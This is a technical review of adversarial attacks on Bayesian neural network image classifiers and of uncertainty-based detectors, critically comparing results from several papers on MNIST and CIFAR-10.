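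In *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018), Ye and Zhu alternated between sampling weights w that make the loss L small on an attacked dataset and sampling an attacked dataset that makes L large. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) prove in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* that no joint distribution fits both steps, so the procedure cannot be sampling from any posterior. The first step requires a joint probability proportional to exp(−L) · p(w) · g, where g may depend on the datasets but not on the weights. The second requires the probability of an attacked dataset to grow with exp(+L). To satisfy both, g would have to contain a factor of exp(2L), which depends on the weights.

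### Putting the attacker into the likelihood

Arce and colleagues answer the objection by changing the model first and then applying Bayes' rule to the new model. They describe the attacker as a random channel p(x′ | x, w), which gives the probability that an image x becomes x′. In their main defence the label depends on the attacked image, which nobody observes, so the likelihood averages over everything that the attacker might do:

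p(y | x, w) = ∫ p(y | x′, w) p(x′ | x, w) dx′

The data D stay fixed, and the posterior is proportional to the prior times these likelihoods. If the channel always produces the worst-case attack and a single best setting of the weights replaces the posterior, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

The logarithm of this average is awkward to optimise, so Arce and colleagues maximise a lower bound, the average of log p(y | x′, w). This gives the standard variational objective with randomly attacked images in place of clean ones, which is very close to what Feng and colleagues objected to. Arce and colleagues mainly add a justification for the objective, which is now a bound on a proper objective for a stated model.

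This justification has a gap, though, because the channel in the formula depends on the image and the weights, but the attacks in the experiments also use the true label. For example, if a network gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5, an attacker might be able to lower the probability of whichever class is correct to 0.3. The two possible labels then each have a likelihood of 0.3. These add up to 0.6 instead of the required 1, so with such an attacker this method is not strictly Bayesian either.

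*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) avoids the problem by using generalised Bayesian inference, which allows a loss in place of the negative log-likelihood and does not require the likelihoods to add up to 1. Its robust posterior uses the loss on attacked inputs and consistently improved robustness in the experiments. But the paper mainly covers linear regression, and nobody has yet shown that the approach extends to neural networks.

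Arce and colleagues tested their defences on a small convolutional BNN for MNIST, trained with mean-field variational inference. They limited the L2 norm of the attacker's changes (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) to 2. Within that limit, the attacker can change all 784 pixels by about 0.07 each, or change a few pixels by more. The results are therefore not comparable with those for attacks limited to 0.3 per pixel.

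| Defence | Clean | PGD, 1 step | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Their standard adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with added noise, half the images clean | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture of attacks and noise | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Attacks from a trained network, half the images clean | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Inference of the clean image at test time | 89% | 83% | 81% |

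In the mixture, an image receives only Gaussian noise with probability 0.4, and otherwise receives a one-step attack on one of three losses. Training includes no multi-step attacks, so the 70% under 50-step PGD is a fairly good sign that the defence generalises.

The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing. Their version also used one-step attacks instead of the usual PGD, and it seems to have gone wrong in places. On a dataset of Californian house prices, the error under PGD was 1.69 for the adversarially trained network and only 0.43 for the undefended one. They say the networks behind the 14% and 67% results on MNIST differ only in the random channel, which here is added Gaussian noise. They report no network trained with noise alone, so it is hard to tell how much the noise contributes by itself.

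Their evaluation passes some of the checks. The network has no normalisation layers to freeze, 50 steps of PGD lower accuracy more than one step does, and they plot accuracy over a range of radii. But they do not report monitoring gradients or running a transfer attack or AutoAttack, so the 70% is best read as an upper limit.

There is more reason to doubt the 81% in the last row. This defence compares the incoming image with a sample of training images, estimates how likely each is to be the original, and averages the BNN's predictions for them. Increasing the attack from one step to 50 lowered its accuracy by only two points, less than the standard deviation of either figure. PGD may just be getting poor gradients through the comparison. The defence is also slow, taking 2,470 milliseconds per image instead of 1.6.

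### Later claims of robustness

Papers have continued to describe BNNs as robust since *Attacking Bayes*. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) builds a BNN with little computation by adding small trainable changes to a pre-trained network. It reports that on CIFAR-10 this BNN resists FGSM, the only attack tested, better than a single network does. That advantage could disappear under PGD, as the 20-point lead of Feng and colleagues' FSVI network under FGSM did on the same dataset.

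*Minimax Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) simply lists greater robustness to gradient attacks among the known properties of BNNs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) is more cautious. Under FGSM on MNIST, its BNN was more accurate than the other models at small radii, but its accuracy dropped sharply at larger ones. The paper also used PGD with ten steps of 1/255, which can move a pixel by at most 10/255 (about 0.04) from its starting value, far too little to test a radius of 0.3.

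Nobody seems to have independently rerun Feng and colleagues' experiment. The closest test comes from a separate group, Arce and colleagues, who trained an undefended BNN and attacked it under a different norm. PGD reduced its accuracy to 6%.

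## Uncertainty as a detector of attacked and unfamiliar images

A BNN that misclassifies nearly every attacked image could still be useful if its uncertainty were high on those images, because it could then reject them or pass them to a person. In this approach, called selective prediction, the BNN gives a prediction only when its uncertainty is at or below a set threshold.

### Two parts of uncertainty

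The usual measure is the entropy of the averaged prediction, −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ, where p̄ₖ is the average probability of class k. It is zero when the BNN is certain of one class and highest when all classes are equally probable. It splits into two parts:

H(E[p(y | x, w)]) = E[H(p(y | x, w))] + I(y; w)

H is entropy, and E is the average over the posterior. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected data uncertainty, is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, and it is high when the image itself is ambiguous. The second term, the epistemic uncertainty, is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or how much one would learn about the weights from the label. It is high when the sampled networks disagree.

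Suppose two networks classify a digit that might be a 1 or a 7. If both give each class a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and all of it is data uncertainty. If one network assigns all its probability to 1 and the other assigns all of it to 7, the average prediction and the total uncertainty are the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. An attack detector should respond more to the second case than the first, since an ambiguous digit is not an attack.

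Total uncertainty is the sum of two parts, neither of which can be negative, so the epistemic part can never exceed the total. Smith and Gal (2018) noted in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that an attacker who pushes the averaged probability of a wrong class close to 1 therefore lowers the epistemic uncertainty along with the total.

### The first detectors

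Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran a dropout network 50 times on each image and measured how much its outputs varied. They combined this with a density estimate, which measures how close the network's internal features for the image are to those for training images in the predicted class. They scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unattacked one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The combined detector reached 0.926 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10.

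How well uncertainty detected attacks depended heavily on when the attack stopped. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose for 83.4% of images if the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image, but for only 4.0% if the attack continued. The network is uncertain about images just past the boundary between two classes, but becomes confident in the wrong class as the attack moves them further from it.

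Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, then attacked the dropout detector directly. Their first attempt failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the attacked images. They next held several dropout networks fixed and attacked the sum of the networks' losses, which fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time. Summing the losses is usually the weaker choice, but it works here because evading the detector requires fooling every network, not just the average.

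The attacker had to make larger changes to the images, whose average L2 norm rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where the changes were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner called this defence the only one of the ten they tested that was "not completely broken". *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) reported good detection with four Bayesian methods, but according to Feng and colleagues it tested only the FGSM attack on MNIST.

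### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal moved to larger photographs. They took a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier already trained on other photographs, and retrained its last layer to tell cats from dogs, with dropout just before that layer. Only the end of the network was therefore random. They ran it 20 times per image and compared attacked images with a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The table gives the AUROC at a radius of 5/255:

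| Attack | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Many steps | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Many steps with momentum | 0.048 | 0.657 |

They concluded that only epistemic uncertainty was useful. They did not present dropout as a convincing defence, and blamed its failures on a crude approximation of the posterior. They said that dropout networks were harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in their own table the many-step attack changed the predicted class more often with dropout switched on (90.0% of images) than with it off (75.7%).

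The 0.071 is far below chance, so the attacked images nearly always had lower total uncertainty than the others. A detector that flagged unusually low uncertainty would have scored about 0.93. An attacker who knew of such a detector could stop closer to the decision boundary, where the uncertainty is higher.

The high epistemic scores are surprising given these low totals. If the attacked images had little total uncertainty, they also had little epistemic uncertainty, so many of the comparison images must have had even less. Feng and colleagues found a reason in the code, which clipped the noisy images' pixel values to the range 0 to 1 even though they ranged from 0 to 255. This erased most of the picture and left the noisy images looking much alike, with very small epistemic uncertainty.

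If half the comparison images were noisy, and every noisy image scored below every attacked image, the noisy images would contribute 0.5 to the AUROC. An overall AUROC of 0.728 would then require only 0.456 against the clean images, which is worse than guessing.

The code also left batch normalisation in training mode, probably because the same switch keeps dropout on. It processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate groups, so each group's statistics could reveal which kind of image it contained. The attack had the double softmax described earlier.

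Feng and colleagues corrected all three faults and plotted accuracy on the remaining images as the BNN rejected more of the uncertain ones. Accuracy would rise if the detector worked, but the curves were flat or falling, and epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. Because the gradients shrank during a 40-step attack, Feng and colleagues also attacked the network with dropout switched off, then started a further attack on uncertainty from the result. This cut accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector.

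They did not recompute the AUROC, which they note is not comparable with selective accuracy. The flat curves are good evidence that rejecting uncertain images did not help, but they don't show what the 0.728 would have been with correct code, or which fault raised it most.

### An attack on accuracy and uncertainty together

For their own networks, Feng and colleagues designed an attack called PGD+, which looks for images that the BNN gets wrong with confidence:

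1. Record the class that the BNN predicts for the original image. The attacker doesn't need the true label.
2. Take 40 PGD steps that raise the loss of the averaged prediction for that class.
3. Starting from the resulting image, take 40 more steps that lower the entropy of the averaged prediction.
4. After every step, clip the image to within the radius of the *original* image, so that the second stage gets no extra room.

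Feng and colleagues found PGD+ stronger than an 80-step attack on accuracy alone, and stronger than an attack on a weighted sum of the two goals. The second stage of PGD+ lowers entropy without checking the predicted class, so if the first stage has not caused a misclassification, the second may increase the BNN's confidence in the correct class.

### Scoring the detector

The evaluation uses average selective accuracy (ASA) on a test set that is half clean and half attacked. The BNN rejects the most uncertain 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99% of the inputs, and ASA is its accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over these rejection rates.

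Suppose that the BNN gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first. At a rejection rate r below one half, the right answers make up 0.5 of the original inputs and the BNN has kept 1 − r of them, so accuracy is 0.5/(1 − r). From r = 0.5 onwards it is 1. The average is

∫₀^0.5 0.5/(1 − r) dr + 0.5 = 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ≈ 84.7%

A fully inverted detector rejects all the clean images first. Accuracy is (0.5 − r)/(1 − r) until r = 0.5, and 0 after that:

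∫₀^0.5 (0.5 − r)/(1 − r) dr = 0.5 − 0.5 ln 2 ≈ 15.3%

Random rejection gives a score of 50%. Feng and colleagues state the best and worst possible scores as 87.5% and 12.5%, because they treat the curves as straight lines. But at a rejection rate of 25%, a perfect detector has an accuracy of 0.5/0.75 = 66.7%, while a straight line would give 75%. This affects how to read their results, because a score of 15.3% is already the worst possible.

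### Detecting attacked images

Each cell gives the ASA in percent under FGSM, PGD and PGD+. The networks are the CNN for the first two datasets and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10:

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.67 / 63.16 / 60.16 | 76.22 / 47.73 / 41.30 | – |
| MCD | 83.33 / 24.58 / 27.33 | 75.31 / 31.92 / 28.89 | 76.97 / 22.85 / 19.73 |
| PSVI | 74.98 / 35.28 / 20.28 | 62.03 / 30.68 / 24.92 | 82.38 / 19.78 / 19.89 |
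| FSVI | 88.53 / 38.79 / 17.52 | 69.59 / 30.94 / 24.17 | 85.16 / 20.82 / 20.09 |

Some FGSM scores exceed 84.7% because FGSM leaves many attacked images correctly classified. Under PGD+, the three CIFAR-10 networks score about 20%, so their uncertainty is worse than useless because it leads the system to reject good images and keep the attacked ones.

Ordinary PGD does nearly as much damage, although it ignores uncertainty. This is probably because it keeps raising the loss after the BNN has made a mistake, which pushes the probability of some wrong class towards 1. The same effect is visible in Feinman's results. PGD+ usually lowers the score further, but for MCD on MNIST it was slightly weaker than PGD.

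Feng and colleagues overstate HMC's failure when they write that all methods fail and come quite close to the minimum. On MNIST, the HMC network scores 60.16% under PGD+, ten points above random rejection, so its uncertainty still carries some information about which images are under attack. On FashionMNIST it scores 41.30%, which is worse than random but far above the other methods.

HMC was also less confident in its mistakes. Averaged over the same rejection rates on MNIST, its loss under PGD+ was 4.45, compared with 10.03 to 10.84 for the other three CNNs. Its samples' predictions may vary more, or an attack tuned to HMC might be more effective. The doubts about how long the HMC chain ran apply here too, so the result is weak evidence of how an exact posterior would behave.

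Feng and colleagues also say that FSVI resists strong attacks on uncertainty better than MCD and PSVI in ResNet-18, but their table gives little support for this. The three CIFAR-10 scores under PGD+ lie within 0.4 points of each other, and PSVI's has a reported spread of 1.51 points. The table also includes no ordinary network, so it doesn't show whether a BNN's uncertainty is more robust than the entropy of a single network.

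All these tests reject inputs based on total uncertainty. The choice of measure may matter more than Feng and colleagues found. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), epistemic measures were worse than the alternatives at detecting FGSM images but the best at detecting PGD images.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A more established use of BNNs is detecting semantic shift, where an input belongs to none of the training classes. Feng and colleagues mixed each test set with an equal number of images from another dataset: clothing for the digit classifier, digits for the clothing classifier, and photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Any answer to an unfamiliar image counts as wrong, so the limits on ASA are the same as before.

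The attacker changes only the unfamiliar images and has a single aim, to lower their uncertainty. Each cell gives the ASA without an attack, under FGSM and under PGD:

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.92 / 61.02 / 47.16 | 77.57 / 61.90 / 45.14 | – |
| MCD | 83.88 / 55.22 / 20.01 | 77.14 / 40.52 / 21.40 | 77.51 / 75.31 / 15.31 |
| PSVI | 83.92 / 48.21 / 18.03 | 75.26 / 46.54 / 16.81 | 79.16 / 72.97 / 15.33 |
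| FSVI | 84.10 / 60.00 / 15.45 | 76.75 / 28.94 / 15.15 | 80.54 / 78.15 / 15.24 |

Without an attack, the MNIST networks were almost perfect detectors. Under PGD, the CIFAR-10 networks fell to the minimum score of about 15.3%, so the BNN was more certain about nearly every attacked house number than about the real test images. Testing with FGSM alone would not have revealed this failure, since it lowered the same networks' scores by only two to six points.

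HMC again does best, with 47.16% on MNIST and 45.14% on FashionMNIST. The attack removed the useful signal without reversing it, but the filter still fails because rejecting images at random would work about as well.

### Attacking the whole predictive distribution

PGD+ is a practical recipe with two separate goals. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce and colleagues let the attacker choose a complete target distribution π over the possible answers and search for the image x′ whose averaged prediction comes closest to it:

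minimise KL(π ‖ p̄(· | x′)) over all x′ within the permitted distance of x

To raise uncertainty, the attacker picks a π that gives every class the same probability. To lower it, the attacker picks a π that puts all its probability on one class k. The divergence is then −log p̄ₖ, which is again the loss of the mean prediction, with k as the target class. A simpler attack from the same paper moves a single expected value, such as a predicted mean, towards a target.

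Arce and colleagues remove the bias that a finite sample introduces into the gradient. They start from a small-sample estimate and define corrections for using twice as many samples, four times as many, and so on. They draw a few of these corrections at random and divide each by its probability of selection, which makes the gradient correct on average without an infinite sample.

The attacks targeted an MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten units each, trained by variational inference. The unfamiliar images were letters from A to J, taken from notMNIST. Before the attacks, entropy was low for digits and higher for letters. The attacks raised it for digits and lowered it for letters. With an L2 limit of 0.5, entropy barely distinguished the two groups, and selective accuracy fell sharply at every threshold.

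This change is very small, about 0.018 per pixel if pixels run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads it evenly, compared with the 0.3 that Feng and colleagues allowed on MNIST. But the network was tiny and the attacker could alter both groups of images, so the two experiments don't show which attack is stronger.

Raising entropy proved easier than lowering it. Arce and colleagues do not explain why, but the split of uncertainty suggests a reason. An attacker can raise entropy by making the individual networks undecided or by making them disagree, and both can happen near a class boundary. For entropy to fall close to zero, nearly all the networks must be confident in the same class.

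Attacks that try to raise uncertainty do not always succeed. In a linear regression with constant noise, the data uncertainty is the same for every input, so the attacker can raise only the epistemic uncertainty. With plenty of varied training data, this part is small, and the attacks had little effect. They did work when two input variables were almost identical, because the data then left some combinations of coefficients poorly determined.

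### Attackers with partial knowledge

The attackers so far knew the whole model. Arce and colleagues also tested attackers who knew less, using a small BNN that predicts wine quality from 11 measurements. The attacker tried to raise the prediction's expected value to 3 by changing the measurements by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. An attacker who did not know the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. The remaining error was 0.43 for an attacker who knew only the seven most informative measurements, and 0.73 for one who had a third of the training data.

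With only the seven least informative measurements, the error was 1.36, and Arce and colleagues call the attack reasonably effective. But if the wine's expected value started at about 1.4, as in their main experiment, the error before the attack was 1.6, so the attack achieved little. In a separate linear regression, an attacker with different data and a different prior found no way to raise the uncertainty.

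These tests involve regression, so they are weak evidence about image detectors. Carlini and Wagner had earlier run a more relevant test, in which they built attacks against one dropout network on MNIST and tried them on another trained on different data. The attacks worked 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes to the images were 15% larger. An attack built to fool many random versions of one network tends to fool a similar network too.

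### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training may protect uncertainty estimates as well as accuracy. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested 23 ordinary networks that other groups had trained on attacked images. For each image, they searched for the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could reach.

The theory covers two classes. Suppose the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the network's output by β. Adversarial training then leads the network to predict z − β(2z − 1) instead of z. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, it predicts 0.74. Because the network starts out less confident, an attacker must shift its output further to produce a very confident prediction. To produce the greatest uncertainty, an attacker must reach the class boundary, which adversarial training makes difficult.

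In the experiments, attacks changed the entropy but did not fully control it. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the highest and lowest entropy ranged from 0.335 to 0.920, out of a possible 2.30. This range excludes one network with a smaller gap, which Ledda and colleagues consider unreliable because its gradients may be masked.

They also attacked images from ten classes that were not in the training data, using a radius of 8/255, as Feng and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. For five of the six networks, the AUROC fell from about 0.82 to between 0.64 and 0.68, which is still better than guessing. For the sixth, it fell from 0.840 to 0.348. When the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, the attack lowered the AUROC by at most 0.09, but most of the networks were poor at detecting digits even before the attack.

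This result is much better than the complete reversal of the CIFAR-10 BNNs, although the two experiments used different unfamiliar images and different scores. The networks were not Bayesian. A single network has no epistemic uncertainty in the sense used here, because that is measured by how much the predictions of several networks differ. Ledda and colleagues leave adversarially trained BNNs to future work.
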